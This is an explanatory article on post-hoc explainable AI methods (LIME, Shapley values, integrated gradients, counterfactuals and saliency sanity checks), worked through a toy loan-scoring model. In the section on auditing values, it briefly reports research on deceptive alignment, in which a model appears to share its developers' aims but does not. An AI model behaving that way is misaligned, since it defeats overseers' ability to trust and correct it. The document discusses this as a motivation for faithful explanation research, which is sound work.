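# Explaining opaque AI models after the fact: what it offers debugging, trust and the legal right to an explanation

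## What makes a model opaque, and what does it mean to explain it afterwards?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, made after training and without changing the model. People need such accounts when they cannot read the reasons off the model itself. This is now the usual situation, because the models that write text or score credit applications may consist of millions or billions of numbers and contain no written rules. The field that develops these techniques is called explainable AI, or XAI. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the present interest as a resurgence, after a burst of work on expert systems more than three decades earlier. Unlike modern networks, expert systems were made of rules that people had written, so an explanation could simply list the rules that had applied.

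When a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model scored her application below the bank's threshold, four people may want an explanation. The woman wants to know whether the refusal was fair and what would get her a different answer next time. The loan officer, who can overrule the score, wants to know whether to believe it in this case. The developer wants to know whether the model has picked up a spurious pattern from old loan files. An auditor wants to know whether the law and the bank's own policy allow the standards the model applies to applicants in general. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that nearly everyone agrees explainable AI is important, but very few check what they are agreeing to.

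### How a network turns an application into a score

Suppose the model is a deep neural network, the design behind most current AI. The application arrives as a row of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. This is written h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, until a final unit produces the score.

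Even in a network with two units, there may be no single number for how much an input affects the output. Suppose a bank uses such a network to score applicants on income, debt and late payments, each scaled from 0 to 1, and refuses anyone who scores below zero. The first unit computes max(0, 2 × income − debt + 0.1), the second computes max(0, debt + 2 × late payments − income − 0.3), and the score is (3 × first unit) − second unit. An applicant with values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 gets 0.2 from the first unit and 1.0 from the second, so her score is −0.4 and the bank refuses her. If her income rises by 0.02, both units change and her score rises by 0.14. For a man whose file differs only in a debt of 0.95, the same increase raises the score by 0.02, because his first unit is at zero and the extra income is too small to lift it. Income therefore affects her score seven times as much as his.

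Two units yield to a pencil. Real networks do not, and size is only part of the reason.

Nobody wrote the network's rules. Training typically starts from random weights, runs the network on past loans and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whatever direction lowers the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. If a weight is 2 and not 1.7, the only reason the developer can give is that 2 produced fewer errors. Unlike a bank's lending manual, the network has no written statement of intent to consult.

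Individual units also don't correspond to single concepts. One concept may spread over many units, and one unit may respond to several concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the leading account of why this happens. Suppose a layer of m units represents d features, with d larger than m. The layer's activity is the sum h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d, in which each feature's value f scales a direction w in m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap, and a reading along one direction also picks up features whose directions overlap with it. The network can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from most inputs.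 In the smallest case, a single number represents two features, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, and they rarely interfere if they seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple cut-off at zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they grow rarer, while any purely linear reading loses at least half the variation in each.

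It is uncertain how far this account holds for large trained networks. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with tiny models and expected some of their findings, but perhaps not all, to carry over to larger ones. Shi and colleagues add that units can have mixed meanings without any overlap, when the directions happen not to line up with individual units. In either case, an investigator cannot look up a single unit and find that it stands for one concept, such as "late payments".

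Models are also hard to explain when their inputs depend on one another. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt an example of Miller's about classifying small creatures. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will call it a spider only if it proves to have eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether the belief rests on the legs, the wings, or weakly on both. Any method that assigns one number to each input has to choose among these answers, and the choice is partly arbitrary. Even very simple models have this problem. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a linear model may show a positive or negative link between vaccination and flu risk, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. In a loan file, income and postcode may depend on each other in the same way.

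The list of every multiplication and addition that led to the applicant's score is a complete and accurate account of it. But that list is as long as the computation and helps no one understand the score, and any shorter account leaves something out.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. Disclosure solves the first. If the bank's model is a ten-line scorecard, anyone who can add will understand it once it is published. Publication does little for people who cannot read code, who need education or expert help. Disclosure does almost nothing about the third kind, because even if the bank published every weight of a deep network, its own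 engineers would understand the model no better than before.

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person as well as the system. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its elements that are relevant to knowing the result. The same credit model can therefore be clear to the bank and opaque to the applicant. Müller calls this shallow opacity, where the institution says that the system has decided but could find out the reasons if it chose to. Under standard opacity, the system is opaque to experts as well. Under deep opacity, no effort by experts could make the system clear, because they cannot possibly know what it might do. The distinction matters in a dispute because a bank that calls its model too complex to explain may simply be unwilling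 to explain it.

### The vocabulary of explanation

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" An interpretable model is transparent in the strict sense that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A short scorecard and a decision tree a few levels deep both meet this standard. Transparency depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton notes that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

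Post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model unchanged and adds an account of it from outside. People routinely explain their decisions to each other in this way. A loan officer can give reasons for rejecting an applicant even though nobody can inspect his neurons, and those reasons may be wrong. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that humans are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons afterwards.

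A local explanation covers one decision or a small neighbourhood of similar cases, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two-unit network shows why a local explanation may not hold for other cases. "Another 0.02 of income adds 0.14 to the score" is exactly right for the woman but wrong for the man with more debt. A global statement about income would have to be vaguer or longer to cover both cases.

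The two properties of explanations that people most often confuse are faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and a plausible one as one that convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. A language generator that has learned to imitate human explanations will produce plausible text about the refused loan, but none of it is guaranteed to be true of the model. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation that simplifies must be wrong somewhere, and they call for measuring faithfulness on a scale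 instead of as a yes or no. This seems right, and it changes the practical question to how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. They apply the same standard to supposedly interpretable models, whose readability, in their view, also has to be checked.

### "Why this rather than that?"

Miller surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and his most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why P happened, they mean why P rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what they had expected. They often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it shut", and then "because she was hot" is a good answer. If it means "rather than turn on the air conditioning", the same answer is useless, because being hot would explain either action.

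The refused applicant may ask why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it refused her and accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. Each question has a different foil and needs its own answer. The three foils match a classification that Miller takes from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, starting from the law, reach a similar view that a useful explanation gives an observer the main factors in a decision, shows whether changing a certain factor would have changed it, or shows why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

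Contrast also makes explaining easier. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) argued that answering a contrastive question requires citing only the difference between the two cases, not all the causes. Miller illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. To explain why the program labelled one a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the creature has six legs instead of eight. The explanation can leave out wings, eyes and stingers, though a full account of what makes something a beetle would need them.

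Philosophers dispute whether every why-question has an unstated foil. Van Bouwel and Weber deny it, and hold that people who ask out of plain curiosity want the whole chain of causes. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite another sceptic, David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks older theories of explanation can handle contrast. The dispute matters little for the loan example, because an applicant who expected approval and was refused has a foil in mind.

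Miller's survey also found that explanations are selective and social. People pick one or two causes from many, partly based on what seems abnormal to them, and fit the answer to what they think the listener already believes. This makes everyday explanation workable but also leaves room for abuse. The explainer may want trust while the listener wants understanding, and Miller grants that a less likely but more convincing explanation could then serve the explainer better. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that explanations could be chosen to discourage people from contesting a decision. For example, a bank whose model relies on postcode could truthfully cite the applicant's debt without mentioning postcode.

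Most technical methods instead fit a simple model to the complicated one, usually around a single decision, and present the simple model as the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this to the use of models in science. Engineers can rely on Newton's physics for much of their daily work because they know it fails at very large and very small scales. The applicant who receives a local approximation of her credit score doesn't know where it fails, so it may mislead her as soon as she reasons beyond her own case. These approximations also depend on foils, or comparison cases, that she never sees. To work out how much her salary contributed to the refusal, a method has to compare it with another salary, because the model can only process applications that include one. The method's designer chooses that other salary. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to her data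 would have changed the result, are closer to everyday explanations, and a computer can check them exactly against the model. However, the change they describe may not be relevant to her.

### What each purpose demands

A developer looking for faults needs an explanation that is, above all, faithful to the model, and can accept one that is long and technical. It has to describe what the model does when it is wrong, including mistakes no sensible person would make. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. An explanation that left out the asthma finding because it seemed medically odd would have hidden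 this fault from the developer.

The loan officer needs a sign of whether this particular score is right, and he can't get that from figures for overall accuracy. An explanation may help with this even if it isn't faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but a developer couldn't use them because they don't reflect how the classifier works. Conversely, a faithful list of factors can leave the officer no better at telling good scores from bad ones.

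The applicant needs an explanation that is short, contrastive and about her own case. It must also be true of the model, because she will act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Lipton adds that, for anyone who wants to contest a decision, the explanation should consist of claims that could turn out false, and there should be some way to challenge them and have the decision changed if they are false. A list of causes may still not satisfy the applicant, because, as Müller observes, people who ask "why?" about such a decision want a justification. If her score fell because of her postcode, that explains the refusal but does not justify it, and it gives her grounds to complain.

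Whether a model's values, meaning the goals and standards its behaviour serves, are sound depends on how it would act in cases nobody has tried yet. Local explanations are poorly suited to judging this. Barez and colleagues argue that training and testing a model by its behaviour alone is not a robust defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. An auditor worried about this needs an explanation that stays faithful to the model even when the model's own statements contradict it. Even for the bank's scoring model, explaining one case at a time is not enough. A true statement that the applicant would have got her loan with less debt answers her question, but an auditor could collect thousands of such statements and never discover that the model turns down almost everyone in one district.

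## How do the main explanation methods work?

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income and debt. I is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 if she doesn't, and D is 1 if her debt is low and 0 if it is high. Her score is 20 + 30I + 10D + 40ID, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 60. The last term adds 40 points only if she has both advantages, so a stable income adds 30 points if her debt is high and 70 if it is low. The refused applicant has neither advantage, so she scores 20. An applicant with only low debt would score 30, one with only a stable income 50, and one with both 100.

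Anyone can understand a model this small by reading its formula, without a special method. It is a useful example because readers can check every step by hand, and because the methods still give different answers. Below, f is the model, x is the input being explained, and f(x) is the model's output.

### LIME: a simple formula for the neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input. It relies on the fact that even a very crooked curve looks nearly straight under enough magnification. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the four-step procedure.

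1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off (deleted words, greyed-out patches), and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance from the original: π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²). The constant σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
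4. Find the linear formula g that makes the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible while using no more than a fixed number of parts.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. The credit example has only four files, so there is no need to sample and each can enter the fit once. Let a file's weight shrink to a quarter for every feature that differs from the applicant's. Her own file then has weight 1, the two files with one change have 0.25 each, and the file with both changes has 0.0625. (In LIME's own weight formula, with ordinary straight-line distance, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.85.) The task is to choose a, b and c in the formula a + bI + cD so as to minimise

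(20 − a)² + 0.25(50 − a − b)² + 0.25(30 − a − c)² + 0.0625(100 − a − b − c)².

The solution is 18.4 + 38I + 18D. The 38 is the weighted average of the points a stable income adds, which are 30 when debt is high and 70 when it is low. Files with low debt carry one fifth of the total weight, so the average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38. Low debt adds 10 points without a stable income and 50 with one, and the same weighting gives 18.

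Whoever runs the method chooses the factor of a quarter, which does not come from the bank's formula. If all four files count equally, the coefficients become 50 and 30, and as the factor shrinks towards zero they approach 30 and 10. The choice can matter to the applicant. With equal weights the fitted formula is 10 + 50I + 30D, which gives exactly 60 to someone with a stable income and high debt. An applicant who trusted it would find a permanent job, reapply and be refused again, with a score of 50. The fit with a factor of a quarter gives that file 56.4, which correctly predicts a refusal, but it gives 74.4 to the file whose actual score is 100.

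With real models, the explanation can even reverse. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows a wavy score curve that depends on a single variable, with straight lines fitted to it around one point over ranges of different widths. Some lines slope upwards and others downwards, so the width of the range alone determines whether increasing the variable seems to help or hurt.

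Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a linear formula may fit badly, so they suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the credit example, the narrower formula accounts for about 87% of the weighted variation in the scores, but this figure gives very little weight to the only file that the bank would approve. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. Random sampling also adds some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to keep this small, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME's results that users should not overlook.

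### Shapley values: an average over all orders

The Shapley value began as a way of dividing up a shared gain. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley considered players who earn something together when each one's usefulness depends on who else has already joined. His solution was to let the players join one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average this over every order in which they could arrive. In an explanation, the players are the features and the gain is the model's output. Feature i gets

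φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

The definition of v(S) is less clear, because each absent feature needs a substitute value. The simplest solution is to take these values from a reference file. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley.

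The reference is an approved applicant with both advantages and a score of 100. The calculation starts with that applicant's values and replaces them with the refused applicant's, one at a time. If income is replaced first, the score falls from 100 to 30 (−70), and replacing debt then lowers it to 20 (−10). If debt is replaced first, the score falls from 100 to 50 (−50), and replacing income then lowers it to 20 (−30). Averaging the two orders gives −50 for income and −30 for debt, which add up to −80, the full difference between the two applicants' scores.

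The refused applicant can also be compared with someone who has a stable income and high debt, and who scores 50. Swapping in the applicant's income lowers the score by 30 points, whether income or debt is swapped first. Swapping in her debt changes nothing, because both people have high debt. The Shapley values are therefore −30 for income and 0 for debt. Debt, which counted heavily against her in the earlier comparison, no longer counts against her, although she and the model are the same.

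People often defend Shapley values by citing a theorem that they are the only way to divide the gain while meeting four conditions. The conditions are that a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, two features that always contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and when two games are added together, so are the shares. The second condition, symmetry, rules out always swapping income first, which would give −70 and −10. Those shares also add up to −80, but they depend on an arbitrary order.

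Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea into wide use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature. They claimed that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the numbers add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding features in one fixed order also satisfies all three, so symmetry must be restored as a requirement. A larger gap is that any such theorem starts from a given v(S), and people who compute Shapley values disagree about what v(S) should be.

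Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over all inputs that share the known values with x. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show what can go wrong using an imaginary removals firm whose model recommends every man and rejects every woman, regardless of how well they lift. Of the applicants, 90% are men, including all the good lifters, so the average recommendation is 0.9. A man who lifts well gets 1. Lundberg and Lee's definition splits the 0.1 difference evenly, with 0.05 for sex and 0.05 for lifting, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. If the absent values come from the whole pool instead, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0. The even split is a reasonable account of what each fact reveals about the output, but it hides half of the discrimination by crediting it to lifting, which the model doesn't use. *Suboptimal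 Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another common option, which fills in the absent values using a causal model of how the features affect each other, though someone has to supply that model.

Shapley values are closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of weighted fit produces them if the weights are right, and they named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. A copy that keeps k of the M parts gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. This weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly in those two cases. With the approved reference, it must give 20 to the applicant's file and 100 to the reference, so the two coefficients must add up to 80. The files that score 50 and 30 get equal weight, and the best fit to them under that constraint gives coefficients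 of 50 for income and 30 for debt. These are the Shapley values with the opposite sign, because the coefficients measure how much each advantage would raise the score and the Shapley values measure how much its absence lowers the score.

People usually compare an input with a group of references. Merrick and Taly show that the result is the average of the Shapley values computed against each member. If half the group has both advantages and half has only a stable income, the refused applicant gets −40 for income and −15 for debt.

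Researchers tried different comparison groups on a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. The model refused a borrower with a high income because it put the risk of default at 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to that risk. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most both times, but anyone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would have thought that income and debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

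An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution for one prediction, but it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, with a positive attribution in some and a negative one in others.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is a set of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For an image, a developer can compute the slope at every pixel and draw the results as a heat map, usually called a saliency map. In the credit example, the slope is 30 + 40D for income and 10 + 40I for debt, which gives 30 and 10 for the refused applicant. The calculation must assume that I and D can take values between 0 and 1, though no real file has such values.

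Gradients can miss an input's influence because a function may be flat at the point being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

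Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to start from a baseline input x′, walk in a straight line to x and collect the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

Feature i gets its change multiplied by its average slope along the path. On the path from the approved reference, I and D fall together from 1 to 0. When both equal t, the slope for income is 30 + 40t, which averages 50 over the path. Income changes by −1, so it gets −50. The slope for debt averages 30, and debt also changes by −1, so it gets −30. As with Shapley values, the numbers add up to the difference between the two outputs.

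A computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. With four steps, the credit example gives −45 and −25, which total −70 instead of the correct −80. With 20 steps, it gives −49 and −29, which total −78. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the total this way and add steps if it is wrong.

The results match the Shapley values here because the only interaction in the formula is a simple product, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it is the smaller of the two along the whole path. Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective, which seems fair. They originally argued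 that integrated gradients were the only path-based method to treat interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions from different sets of conditions.

The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference in Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents a complete absence of signal, such as an all-black image for photographs. But any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero even if it belongs to the object in the picture. In the loan example, the refused applicant's file is all zeros, so an all-zero baseline would make both of her attributions zero.

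### Counterfactuals: the nearest different outcome

Counterfactual explanations don't share anything out among the features. Wachter and colleagues, who devised the method with people affected by automated decisions in mind, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They look for the input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

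where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input. The first term punishes inputs that miss the target, and the second punishes large changes. Training a network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. Here the computer holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the nearest solution, though the others may be useful as alternatives.

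For the refused applicant, a stable income alone would raise the score from 20 to 50, and low debt alone would raise it to 30. Neither reaches the 60 needed for approval, so both have to change. Her Shapley values don't show this. Income has a value of −50 against the approved reference, so she might add 50 points to her 20 and expect a stable income alone to bring her to 70. But the 50 is the average of a 70-point gain when debt is low and a 30-point gain when debt is high, so she would gain only 30 points while her debt stays high.

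A search that treats I and D as ordinary numbers has a different problem. If distance is the sum of the two changes, the nearest point with a score of 60 has I at about 0.84 and D at about 0.34, values that no person could have. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned fractions and negative numbers. They solved this by running the search separately for each permitted value.

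The grade example also shows how much depends on the measure of distance. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, and the search was for the nearest student with an average prediction. With squared distance, a point of grade average cost the same as a point on the exam, and the answer was a student with an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. Wachter and colleagues prefer

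d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. Changes then count in proportion to how much people usually differ, and the sum of absolute values favours answers that alter only a few features. With this measure, the student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

For the two black students in the same table, the answers included changing their race to white, which proves that the network's prediction for them depended on race. An answer that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, since it describes only one of many possible changes. Wachter and colleagues also warn that the same mathematics can produce tiny, almost invisible changes to a photograph that make a network mislabel it. A nearby input is useful as an explanation only if it could occur in reality.

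### Training data and concepts

Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the applicant's score would change if one past loan had counted slightly more or less in training. The usual estimate multiplies the gradient of the error on the past loan, the inverse of a matrix that describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, and the gradient of the output being explained. A bank could use this to find the past loans that led its model to give a stable income so much weight.

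Concept-based methods explain a model's output in terms of ideas that people use, rather than pixels or other raw inputs. To find out whether stripes matter when a network labels an image "zebra", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, runs both sets through the network, and finds the direction in one of its layers that best separates them. The slope of the zebra score along that direction shows whether more "stripiness" inside the network raises the score. The researcher has to think of the concept first, whereas some newer tools for language models look for directions without being given concepts in advance.

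### What each method needs from the model

LIME and the general forms of SHAP need only a way to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, though SHAP also needs some reference data. In principle, an outsider could run them through the bank's application form, but this would take a great many applications. Exact Shapley values require the output for every combination of present and absent features. With a single reference, that means 4 runs for two features, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. According to Lundberg and Lee, the computation required for an exact fit with M features is on the order of 2ᴹ + M³.

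Sampling only some of the possible orders takes less computation, about one model run per feature for each order. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order still takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Using too few samples can make the estimate too imprecise to be useful. When Merrick and Taly used 100 references in the bicycle model, the estimate for the hour of the day was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. When they used all of their test data, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

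LIME's computing time is the number of altered copies multiplied by the time the model takes to run once. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

Someone who can see inside the model can often avoid most of this work. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. There are also fast versions for decision trees and deep networks. Lundberg and Lee's version for networks works backwards one layer at a time, but Sundararajan and Najmi object that its answers depend on how the network arranges the calculation. If the model multiplies three features that all equal 1, with a baseline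 of zeros, each should get a third of the credit, but the layered method gives half to the feature multiplied in last and a quarter to each of the others.

A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients repeat this pair of passes 20 to 300 times, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, who needed up to 1,000 repetitions for a translation system. Both methods need access to the gradients, so in practice only the model's owner can use them, unless the owner has published the weights. They also need a model with usable gradients, which excludes decision trees.

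Counterfactual searches also run fastest with gradients but don't require them. For a model with twenty yes-or-no features, trying every change to one or two features takes 210 runs. Influence functions require the most, because they need the weights and the training data. They also use a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so anyone working with a large network has to approximate it. Concept-based methods need the network's internal activity and a set of example pictures for each concept.

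### Choosing the comparison

All the answers for the refused applicant are arithmetically correct. They differ because they answer different questions about her.

| Question | Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How steeply does the score rise from her present file? | Gradient | 30 | 10 |
| What does each advantage add, mostly judging by files like hers? | LIME-style fit, factor 0.25 | 38 | 18 |
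| What does each advantage add, if all four files count equally? | LIME-style fit, factor 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Why did she score 20 rather than 100? | Shapley or integrated gradients, approved reference | −50 | −30 |
| Why did she score 20 rather than 50? | Shapley or integrated gradients, reference with stable income and high debt | −30 | 0 |
| What would have got her the loan? | Counterfactual | must change | must change |

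*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood, and that none of them can be best in every neighbourhood. An explanation should therefore state the neighbourhood or reference it uses, because someone who sees only "income −50, debt −30" can't tell what the numbers are relative to. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about a complex model unless there is also some assurance that the model is simple or the explanation is stable nearby.

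Merrick and Taly want the person who asked for the explanation to choose the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a bank could pick a reference that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age, so that the explanation mentions only what she can act on. The bank could use the same method to hide the influence of other features. If it compared each refused applicant with approved people from her own postcode, postcode would get exactly zero in every Shapley explanation, however heavily the model relied on it.

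## Do these explanations describe what the model actually does?

Anyone can check an explanation of a two-feature credit model against the model's formula, but people mostly use explanation methods on models they can't check this way. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark modeled on software unit tests, points out that most measures therefore show only how an attribution method compares with others, not whether it is any good. Researchers can build toy models whose correct attributions they know in advance, but a method that succeeds on those may still fail on a network with millions of weights.

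### Tests that delete features

Without an answer key to check an explanation against, researchers usually delete part of the input and measure how the output changes. If an explanation ranks three words of a film review as the most important, the model's output should drop sharply without them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls this drop comprehensiveness. A related measure, sufficiency, is the drop when the model gets only those three words, so a smaller drop is better. The taxonomy also lists a check that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Shapley values and integrated gradients pass this check by construction, so it can't measure how faithful they are.

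Deletion tests, like Shapley values, need a substitute for whatever is removed. In a photograph, the tester paints a region grey, blurs it or fills it with noise, and the result may look like nothing in the training data. If a network stops recognising a dog once a grey square covers its ear, the cause may be the missing ear or the unfamiliar square. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on the substitute, both in deletion tests and in insertion tests, which add features to an empty input.

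A test called Remove and Retrain gets round this by retraining the model without the deleted features, so that it learns from inputs with the same gaps. However, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that people often have to explain models they have no access to and so can't retrain. The retrained model is also a different model, and it may perform well without a feature the original relied on because another feature carries the same information.

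Some explanations criticized as unfaithful describe the model correctly but are misread as facts about the world. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the thing the model predicts. Suppose the readings from a blood test for a disease drift with temperature. A model can predict the disease better by correcting for temperature, even though temperature has nothing to do with the disease. An explanation that gives importance to temperature is then faithful to the model, and it would mislead a doctor only if the doctor took it to mean that temperature is related to the disease.

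### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test explanations without knowing the correct one. The test erases what a network has learned and checks whether its explanations change. If a saliency map stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

They did this in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the rest unchanged. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

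Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did the maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by GradCAM's. The maps from both methods barely changed when the weights were randomized. After the label test, Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

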